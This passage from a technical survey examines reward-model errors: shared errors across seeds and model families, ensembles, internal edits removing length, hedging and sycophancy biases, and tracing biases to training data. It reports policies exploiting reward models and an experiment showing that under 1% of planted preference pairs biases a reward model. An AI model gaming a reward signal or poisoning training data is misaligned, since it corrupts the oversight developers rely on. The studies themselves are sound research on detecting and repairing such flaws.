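The ties subset had another 195. The subsets with the most patterns have the fewest failures, so the number of patterns in the data is a poor guide to the number of error clusters. The patterns may help the reward model reach the right answer, or right and wrong answers in those subsets may differ in more ways.

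The counts are also inflated. On the focus subset, "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words" are separate entries. On the safety subset, the strongest patterns are refusal phrases, but refusing is the correct behaviour, so a model that rewards these phrases is mostly scoring correctly.

Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on classifiers show why the missing stage matters. Of ten patterns in a logical inference dataset, one classifier relied on nine and another on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of one label by ten, yet neither classifier used it. On two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns had a measurable effect.

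### Many clusters or many names

A list of descriptions can cover most of a reward model's errors even when the errors are scattered. Suppose a language model proposes 20 unrelated descriptions, each true of 10% of pairs whether or not the reward model ranks them correctly. Then $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of the errors will fit at least one description, but so will 88% of the correct rankings, so the descriptions don't explain the errors.

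Names invented in this way should fail a test on new prompts. The ten biases in Skywork's reward model passed such a test with three different editors, so they are real preferences of that model, at least within their topics. A bias that adds 0.6 to the reward reverses only close comparisons, but one that adds 2.8 can reverse a comparison in which the better answer had a predicted 94% chance of winning.

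The biases could replicate and still overlap. To check, an auditor could add two of the attributes to the same answer. If the biases are distinct, their effects should roughly add up. If both arise because the reward model gives curt refusals low scores, the second attribute should change the score little once the first is there.

Developers mostly need to know what share of natural errors the list covers, beyond the share of correct rankings it covers. The last column of the table of biases gives a rough upper limit. Uncited quotations appeared in 1.6% of answers, so only about 3% of random pairs on that topic would have one answer with an uncited quotation and one without, and the bias can't cause errors in more pairs than that. Triple spaces would cause practically none. Praise for vigilance is common enough to differ in 44% of pairs, but it has the smallest effect of the ten. These biases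 seem real but mostly too rare to account for many errors on ordinary answers. That could change during reinforcement learning, because a policy that happens to produce one of these attributes can be rewarded for it and come to produce it more often.

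## Whether separately trained reward models make the same errors

The searches in the previous section each examined one reward model. A second model trained on the same preference pairs with a different random seed would make some of the same errors and some different ones. The seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, which here include the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. An error that disappears when developers change only the seed is particular to one training run. If every run produces the error, the cause must be something the runs share, such as the preference pairs, their labels or the pretrained language model. Comparing models therefore gives evidence about an error's cause even when nobody can describe the error.

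### Shared errors and clustered errors

Whether models share an error is a different question from whether the error belongs to a cluster. All four combinations occur:

| | Clustered | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared by separately trained models** | Every model gives long summaries undue reward | Every model memorises the same randomly mislabelled training pairs |
| **Particular to one seed** | Performance on questions with several right answers changes with the seed | One model gives a high score to an off-topic answer that the others score low |

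The long summaries and the off-topic answer come from an experiment in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models memorise wrong labels, and two models trained on the same pairs can easily memorise the same wrong labels. If those labels are wrong at random, the models share the resulting errors, but the errors are scattered.

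The ties subset of *RewardBench 2* contains questions with several right answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds. The overall score varied by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ties score varied by 0.072. With the seed fixed, the variation on ties fell to 0.008. Scores on small subsets always vary more, but if the result on each of the 102 ties questions were an independent coin toss, the share of correct answers would vary by only about 0.05. The seed therefore seems to affect many of these questions together, though five runs give only a rough estimate and the ties score isn't a simple share of correct answers.

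### What averaging removes

A reward model ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, usually by averaging. Suppose each of $k$ models gives an answer its true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is positive, each error can be split into a part common to all the models, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part particular to one model, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by $k$:

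$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ and $k = 5$, the variance of the models' average is $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$ of a single model's variance. A hundred models would lower it to 0.604, and no number of models could bring it below 0.6. Averaging the five models reduces variance as much as averaging $k/(1+(k-1)\rho) \approx 1.5$ independent ones.

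*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a matching formula for disagreement, the variance of the models' scores around their average. If the models have no constant offsets from one another, expected disagreement is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(k-1)/k$, or 0.32 of a single model's error variance in this example. This is exactly the share that averaging removes, so disagreement does not measure the 0.68 that remains.

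They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model overrates long answers by one point. Their scores would match those of perfect models if long answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or answers that a program can check.

### Five pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the pretrained model contributes to shared errors. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text the model saw. They fine-tuned each pretrained model with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts,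 the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The same models often disagreed about which summary was best when they had many to choose from:

| Summaries to choose from | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
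| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The preference data do not determine how a model will score unfamiliar answers, so equally accurate models can score them differently. Their scores differed even more when reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

Using a reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from that same model by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when other reward models with the same pretraining seed scored the summaries, and 1.68 points when models with different pretraining seeds did. About a quarter of the original gain therefore disappeared under models with different pretraining seeds, and roughly half of that quarter disappeared even under models with the same seed. The remaining three quarters combine real improvement with any errors that all the models share.

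Combining five reward models into an ensemble removed some of the errors. A larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by a single reward model above the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and to 90.0% for one whose members differed in pretraining seed. The larger model had the same training data, so it could share the other models' errors, but PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model without that training, also favoured the ensembles over single models.

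Some errors persisted in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, both the summaries and the longest passage they copied from the post had doubled in length. On a chat task, the share of answers formatted as lists reached about 50% with the ensemble and with each of three members used alone. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so the labels didn't obviously favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had pushed the answers so far from the training data that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The five T5 models had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference pairs, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the shared errors.

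### Preferences inherited from the base model

Training different base models on the same preference pairs isolates the effect of the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, began by comparing ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, before any preference training.

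Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that much data, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others. Two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve features of the base model.

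These preferences show that a whole family of models can share an easily identified leaning, though they aren't strictly reward model errors, because the question has no correct answer. An ensemble of reward models built on Llama would agree about it regardless of their seeds, and that agreement would look like confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also examines how reward scores correlate with the style of particular language models.

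### Errors shared across model families

Models from different companies also make many of the same errors, even though mixing base models should cancel such inherited preferences. The best measurements come from language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families compared answers in 1,000 RewardBench pairs. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and the 99.5% that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached. *SynthAVE* (2026) made a similar measurement with 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping, and Afrin and Shihab did so with models that output scores.

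| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, RewardBench pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Kohli, logical inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Afrin and Shihab, scored answers | 4 | About 0.56 (implied) | 1.5 |

Using models from different families makes their errors less correlated, but not by much. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's RewardBench test, the difference was only 0.11, and on logical inference, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies.

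More capable language models seem to make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analysed the exam answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and higher for more accurate models even after accounting for the company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. It also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even at equal accuracy. A developer who uses such a judge to label preference pairs could pass its errors on to every reward model trained on those labels.

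The 2023 findings therefore still hold, and shared errors are a wider problem than Eisenstein and colleagues could show with one family of models. Ensembles still help a little. On school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab used the average score of five models to choose among 32 solutions. This picked a correct solution 2.8 points more often than the single models did on average, and no more complex way of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging.

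Wrong labels can inflate these correlations, because every model that judges a mislabeled pair correctly is counted as wrong. If two judges each make independent errors on 5% of pairs, and 5% of the labels are also wrong at random, their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.45, about what Kohli measured on RewardBench. But label errors probably aren't the main explanation there, because annotators who rechecked some of RewardBench's hardest items agreed with nearly all the labels.

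Kohli's logical inference test also gives some evidence on whether shared errors cluster. Nine judges had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. "Contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong verdicts on these items, although it was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the whole set. But each item has only two wrong options, so if the 51 items had the same mix of correct answers as the whole set, choosing a wrong option at random would give "contradiction" about 42% of the time. A tendency to choose "contradiction" too often therefore leaves most of the shared error unexplained.

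### Disagreement as a sign of error

Developers can use disagreement between models to choose which pairs people should check, or as an alarm during training. Kohli's inference data show how well the first use might work:

| Judges' verdicts | Items | Majority wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 9.1% | 29 |
| Some disagreement | 681 | 36.9% | 251 |

Checking every item on which the judges disagreed would catch 90% of the panel's errors, but it would mean checking 68% of the items, which contain errors at only 1.3 times the overall rate. The panel is wrong on 9% of unanimous items, compared with 28% of all items, but if the judges' errors were independent, it would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items.

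Disagreement between reward models may reveal errors better on unusual answers than on ordinary ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained two reward models with different seeds and used a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. On ordinary answers, disagreement between the two had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On answers from a policy trained to exploit one of the models, the correlation was −0.70. The second figure is partly a product of the method, because the policy earned reward for finding answers that the other model scored low. Low quality also doesn't imply a reward model error, since both models may correctly give a bad answer a low score. The long summaries in the 2023 experiment were also unusual, but every model rewarded them, so checking for disagreement could easily have missed them.

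The models in many ensembles share most of their parameters to save computing power. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model. No method was consistently best, and the choice of language model mattered more than the method. Scoring networks that share a frozen model also share the flaws in its representations, so their errors should be even less independent than those of ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed. *RewardUQ* also found diminishing gains from larger models, which it attributes to overconfidence.

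Disagreement between reward models can also reflect differences between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained ensembles of eight reward models to match how human votes split on each pair. The ensembles matched the splits better than an ideal single model that always chose the majority's answer. When such an ensemble divides five to three, the most likely explanation may be that people would divide in much the same way, in which case more labels for that pair would not produce a correct answer.

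## What editing the reward model's internals shows

Comparing separately trained reward models can show that they share a cause of error, but not where in the network that cause lies. Researchers look for it in the hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the network computes from a prompt and an answer just before it outputs a score. If a group of errors depends on one direction in the space of hidden states, removing that direction should remove the errors, even if they span many topics.

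### Finding and removing a direction

In most reward models the last step is linear. The model multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a fixed list of weights $w$, called the reward head, so that $r = w^\top h + b$. To find the direction for hedging, for example, a researcher takes answers that hedge and the same answers without the hedge, averages the hidden states of each group, and scales the difference to length one:

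$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}} \rVert}.$$

This is a difference-of-means probe, and $p^\top h$ measures how far an answer lies along it. Null-space projection subtracts that component from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves nothing along $p$, and a smaller value removes only part of it. To remove several attributes, researchers first make the probes perpendicular to one another, so that they don't subtract the same component twice. Putting $h'$ into the formula for the score gives

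$$w^\top h' + b = \big(w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h + b,$$

so projecting the hidden state has the same effect as changing the reward head. The rest of the network stays as it was, and the edit requires no retraining.

Useful information may lie partly along the same direction. Suppose another direction separates right answers from wrong ones. If its cosine with $p$ is 0.3, the projection leaves 95% of its length, but if the cosine is 0.9, only 44% remains. An edit that removes a bias can therefore also make the model worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

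### Length, hedging and position

*One Bias After Another* tests this method on five reward models: three from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older, weaker one built on the language model DeBERTa. In the length test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem in a set of school maths problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. Llama then expanded the correct solutions to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

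| Reward model | Short correct solution: before | After projection | Long correct solution: before | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

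The DeBERTa model is at chance when the two solutions have similar lengths. Its 84% accuracy on long solutions came entirely from a preference for length, and the projection returns it to near chance. The four newer models have the opposite bias and penalise a correct solution for being long, by up to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the usual preference for length, and the paper concludes that such curation can overcorrect. The projection closed about three quarters of the gap in three of these models, but only about a quarter in Skywork's Llama model.

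On RM-Bench, however, the AllenAI model strongly favours long, formatted answers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ranked 90.7% of Easy pairs correctly but 43.8% of Hard ones. Padding a finished maths solution seems to lower the model's score for it, while extra detail and Markdown raise scores. "Length bias" therefore covers two opposite effects, and a developer who corrected one could easily make the other worse.

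Hedging had a larger and more uniform effect. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork's Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a blunt wrong one on 26.5% of the maths questions before the projection and 68.1% after it. The projection nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging across the five models.

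The edit also revealed a pattern that the bias had hidden: the model's preference for blunt wording depended more on whether it could identify the correct answer. Before the projection, Skywork's Qwen 8B model preferred the blunt wording of a correct answer on 97% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 92% of those it had ranked wrongly. Afterwards, the figures were 68% and 48%.

Removing a direction entirely can make a reward model worse. In a related test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model favoured and whether it had ranked the question correctly. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the same Qwen model. For Skywork's Llama model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength projection left it unchanged. The direction in the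 Llama model evidently carried information about confidence as well as bias.

Reward models also favour answers based on their position in a list of options. With four options, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and the questions (the paper's summary gives the range as 2 to 28%). Projection reduced the largest figure, DeBERTa's on maths questions, from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but left Skywork's Llama model at nearly 8 points on the same questions.

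### What the repairs did to ordinary accuracy

The most damaging edit lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the edits didn't raise accuracy, and neither did the counterfactual training of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the scores change in ways that matter for training. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 but moved accuracy by only 0.1 points. The policy's odds depend on this gap divided by $\beta$, so using the edited model in an existing training run would act like making the KL penalty nearly four times as strong.

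Best-of-N selection is a more realistic test of the length repair. When each reward model chose among 64 solutions to each maths problem, the projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. For those four, the correlation between score and length within a question was already below 0.04 in absolute value before any edit. The length penalty that appeared large on rewritten solutions caused little error among the solutions a policy wrote on its own.

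### Agreement with the user

The method fails to correct reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. The researchers added a suggested answer to each prompt and kept only the questions that the reward model could answer correctly without it. The best model still scored a wrong suggestion above the correct answer 24% of the time, compared with 58% for AllenAI's model and 63% for DeBERTa's.

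They then built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the suggestion, and projected it out. Averaged over the five models and four sets of questions, harmful agreement fell from 44% to 38%. But helpful agreement, where the reward model accepts a correct suggestion on a question it had got wrong, fell more than four times as much, from 51% to 27%.

The likely reason is that the hidden state represents agreement but barely represents whether the suggestion being agreed with is right. A linear classifier for distinguishing agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77. Agreement may well have its own direction, but only agreement with wrong suggestions is an error.

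*One Bias After Another* sorts biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging and position) and high-complexity ones that resist linear edits. To support this, the researchers trained a classifier to detect each attribute from the hidden state, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For hedging, the AUC fell from 0.81–1.00 to 0.52–0.56, so one direction contained nearly all the information the classifier had used to detect it. Length was still detectable in the smallest Skywork model, with an AUC of 0.77, which suggests that this model encodes length in several directions.

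The test separates simple from high-complexity biases less cleanly than the labels suggest. The AUC for the second high-complexity bias, a preference for the style of particular language models, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 in AllenAI's model. Position bias, which is classed as simple, had almost the same result in Skywork's Llama model, falling from 0.64 to 0.52.

To measure the preference for a model's style, the researchers took $s_m(y \mid x)$, the log-probability per byte that language model $m$ gives an answer, and compared it with the other nine models in a panel of ten:

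$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x).$$

A high value means the answer is unusually typical of model $m$. Across 4,800 answers, the average size of the correlation between this quantity and the reward was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variance in the ranking of scores. The strongest correlation was 0.37, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose style all five reward models favoured, including those built on Llama. The paper treats this as contamination of the reward, but answers typical of a good language model may score higher because they are better, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

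### Switching off sparse features

A single direction can mix several things, so other researchers split the hidden state into features with sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues also used on preference data. Sun and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and strip the markup from a copy of each, then looked for features that responded strongly and consistently to the difference. Most of the best candidates were in the second to fourth of Llama's 32 layers, where the network handles the surface of the text. One responds to the asterisks that mark bold type.

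Switching off ten of these features raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Easy pairs and 1.0 on pairs with matching styles, so overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 42 points to about 30. The ten features account for roughly 30% of the style bias on this benchmark, and the rest may come from length and detail, which these features don't represent.

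Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers at each layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and in one Skywork model the bias reversed, with 20.8% accuracy on Easy pairs and 81.5% on Hard. They conclude that editing requires sparse features, which seems too strong because their subtraction takes the same amount from every answer, formatted or plain. Null-space projection removes only each answer's component along the direction, and it left RewardBench 2 accuracy nearly intact.

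Applying the features found in the Skywork model to five other reward models built on Llama raised Hard accuracy in all five. In the Tulu reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The models share the features because they share a base model, but each depends on them to a different degree, so an edit tuned on one model can make another much less accurate on Easy examples.

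Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model from the start. Their model, SARM, runs the first half of a Llama model, converts its hidden state into feature activations $z_i$, and adds them up with learned weights:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i(x,y).$$

GPT-4o described each feature based on the texts that activated it. A feature for harmful advice has a negative weight. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts rose and the other scores barely moved. They do not report a fall in errors.

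SARM's best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8. SARM still failed 57.5% of the items on precise instructions but only 4.0% of those on focus, so its errors were about as concentrated as those of ordinary reward models. Whether an answer obeys an unusual constraint depends on how the answer relates to the prompt, and that relationship may be hard to express as a fixed weight on any one feature.

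### Choosing edits for each dataset

These methods need someone to name the bias first, and they apply the same correction everywhere. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a set of edits in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset. The edits cover seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

The researchers first trained an autoencoder to learn how the reward model represents each attribute. They trained it on differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers, and reserved one entry $z_a$ of its latent vector for each attribute $a$. For example, they trained the length entry to track differences in word count and to move in the right direction when a language model lengthened or shortened an answer. Another entry captured changes caused by rewriting itself, a problem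 that Reber and colleagues solved by rewriting twice.

Next they computed the direction in which hidden states vary together with the attribute, and edited the reward head along it:

$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a), \qquad w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

This is the same projection formula, with $C_a$ in place of the probe. At $\lambda = 1$ the edited score no longer correlates with the attribute on the data used to find $C_a$. The $\lambda$ used for each attribute is the one that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points.

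For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes twice, by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. The ranking uses the answers but no preference labels. One version applies the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models, with the better of two retraining methods for comparison.

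| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 real votes in which a person rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The edits raised accuracy to 51%, about chance, so they may have removed a preference for style without adding any ability to judge these pairs. All three benchmarks consist of pairs on which a bias tends to lower accuracy. Only the two-point limit accounts for accuracy lost on pairs where the longer answer is better. Sun and colleagues measured both gains and losses and found that they nearly cancelled.

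On two of the three benchmarks, choosing an edit for each benchmark added about five points over always using the edit that had worked best on the original preference data. On RM-Bench, the fixed edit did slightly better, gaining 6.6 points compared with 6.2. Choosing an edit also takes little data. With 100 pairs from each subset of JudgeBiasBench, the method picked the same top edit as with the full set in 89% of trials.

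Liu and colleagues then trained two small policies by reinforcement learning, using one of the reward models with and without the edits. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
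| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward model prevented most or all of the growth in length without reducing quality. The sycophancy figures are based on only a handful of answers. The reward model in this test, RM-Mistral-7B, was also the most biased of the five on Arena-StyleConflict, so other reward models would probably benefit less.

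### Errors with a name and errors with a direction

An error can be local in meaning, so that a short phrase describes it, or local in the network, so that one direction controls it. The reward model's penalty for hedging is local in both senses. Its tendency to reward agreement with a mistaken user is easy to describe, but no single edit isolates it.

An edit aimed at one bias can also improve accuracy on tests of others. In the reward model GRM-8B, BiasReducer's sycophancy edit raised accuracy by 11 points on both RM-Bench's Hard pairs and Arena-StyleConflict, which test length and formatting. In RM-Mistral-7B, the corresponding edit slightly lowered accuracy on both. The label "sycophancy" describes the examples Liu and colleagues used to find the direction, which in GRM-8B evidently affects much more than sycophancy.

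A comparison within BiasReducer suggests why. The autoencoder has its own vector for each attribute, which it uses to rebuild hidden states. Editing along that vector improved accuracy by about half a point on each benchmark, while editing along the covariance direction improved it by 6 to 16 points. The covariance edit works better partly because it is less specific. Its direction includes whatever tends to accompany the attribute in ordinary answers, so the edit removes several related preferences together.

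Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, found directions without relying on an attribute's name. They took pairs of legal and policy answers of the same length and structure, in which one answer contained a planted flaw, such as a missing caveat. For each of three or four kinds of flaw, they averaged the differences in hidden state over the pairs that fooled the reward model, then removed the resulting directions from the reward head. Accuracy on those flaws rose by an average of 21 points across eight reward models. In RM-Mistral-7B, the same edit raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 25% to 49% in code and from 31% to 53% in maths, although it was derived entirely from legal and policy questions.

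They also split each direction into a part aligned with general writing style and a remainder particular to the flaw. Removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. Part of that larger gain is arithmetic, because projecting out the whole direction also subtracts cross terms that removing the parts separately does not. Still, the direction that caused the errors matched neither general style nor the particular flaw, the two causes a person would have named.

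Auditors shouldn't conclude that errors have separate causes just because they can't describe what the errors have in common, or assume that a single edit will fix errors they can describe. If one edit does fix a set of errors, that is evidence of a common cause. A failed edit is weaker evidence that the errors are scattered, because a common cause may involve several directions, or one that the model also uses for something useful.

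### Patching a reward model

Editing the reward head takes little compute and is easy to undo, so it is a sensible first repair when an auditor can build pairs that isolate the fault. The auditor should measure the sign and size of the bias in each reward model, since a standard length penalty would worsen the four newer models on long maths solutions. The test set should include pairs where the better answer has the attribute and pairs where the worse answer has it, because otherwise an edit that merely reverses the bias will look like a success.

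Fixing some faults requires information that the reward head can't extract from the hidden state. For example, to penalise only undeserved agreement, a reward model has to detect whether the user is right, which may require new training data or an external check on facts. The same is probably true of missed instructions and factual errors. These make up most of the failures on RewardBench 2, and none of these edits targets them.

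An edit is also known to work only on the answers it was tested on. Training with BiasReducer's edits went well for eighty rounds, but a policy optimised more strongly may produce answers where the same attribute takes a different form, or exploit a bias that the auditor never measured.

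## Tracing errors to training data and repairing them with data

Edits to the reward head can't supply information that the hidden state lacks, so some errors need new or corrected training data. A developer who knows which preference pairs cause an error can delete them, change their weight or collect new pairs that counteract them. But an error may come from thousands of unrelated pairs that each contribute a little, and then there is no small set to fix.

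### How few pairs can create a bias

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how many preference pairs it takes to bias a reward model toward formatted answers. They started with UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-labelled preference pairs, and deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in format and the formatted one was marked as preferred. They trained a reward model on the mixture and counted how often it chose the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind, where an unbiased model would choose it half the time.

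| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Chooses bold text | Chooses a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not tested | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. But the conditions were favourable, because the deletions had removed any evidence against the planted preference and the test pairs had identical content, which makes a small bias look large.

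The same bias can also come from a slight imbalance spread across a dataset. When Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without the deletions, the reward model chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Yet in one version of that dataset, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected ones. This imbalance involves thousands of ordinary pairs, so an error that is easy to identify may not be traceable to a few hundred examples.

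Deleting the pairs with bold text or lists removed the bias but also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 points in each category. Zhang and colleagues got a better result by keeping all the data and training two scores together, one for quality and one for formatting. Using only the quality score, the model chose responses with bold text 50.5% of the time and responses with lists 53% of the time, and accuracy in each category rose or stayed within about a point of the original.

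They also tested OffsetBias, a reward model made by further training an existing model on pairs designed to counter several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The new pairs had not been designed with formatting in mind. Data aimed at some biases can evidently make another worse, so an auditor should retest for every bias after each repair.

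### Finding the pairs behind a known bias

An influence function estimates how the loss on a chosen validation set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. For training pair $j$ with loss $\ell_j$, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_j = -\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_j,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the pair makes the reward model worse on the validation set.

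Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions could find corrupted labels. They flipped 6.6% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour the longer answer. Their validation set contained only pairs in which the preferred answer was short and helpful. Influence separated the flipped pairs from the rest with an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on the reward model's uncertainty or on similarity to the validation pairs. For labels flipped to favour sycophantic answers, the AUC of influence was 0.71.

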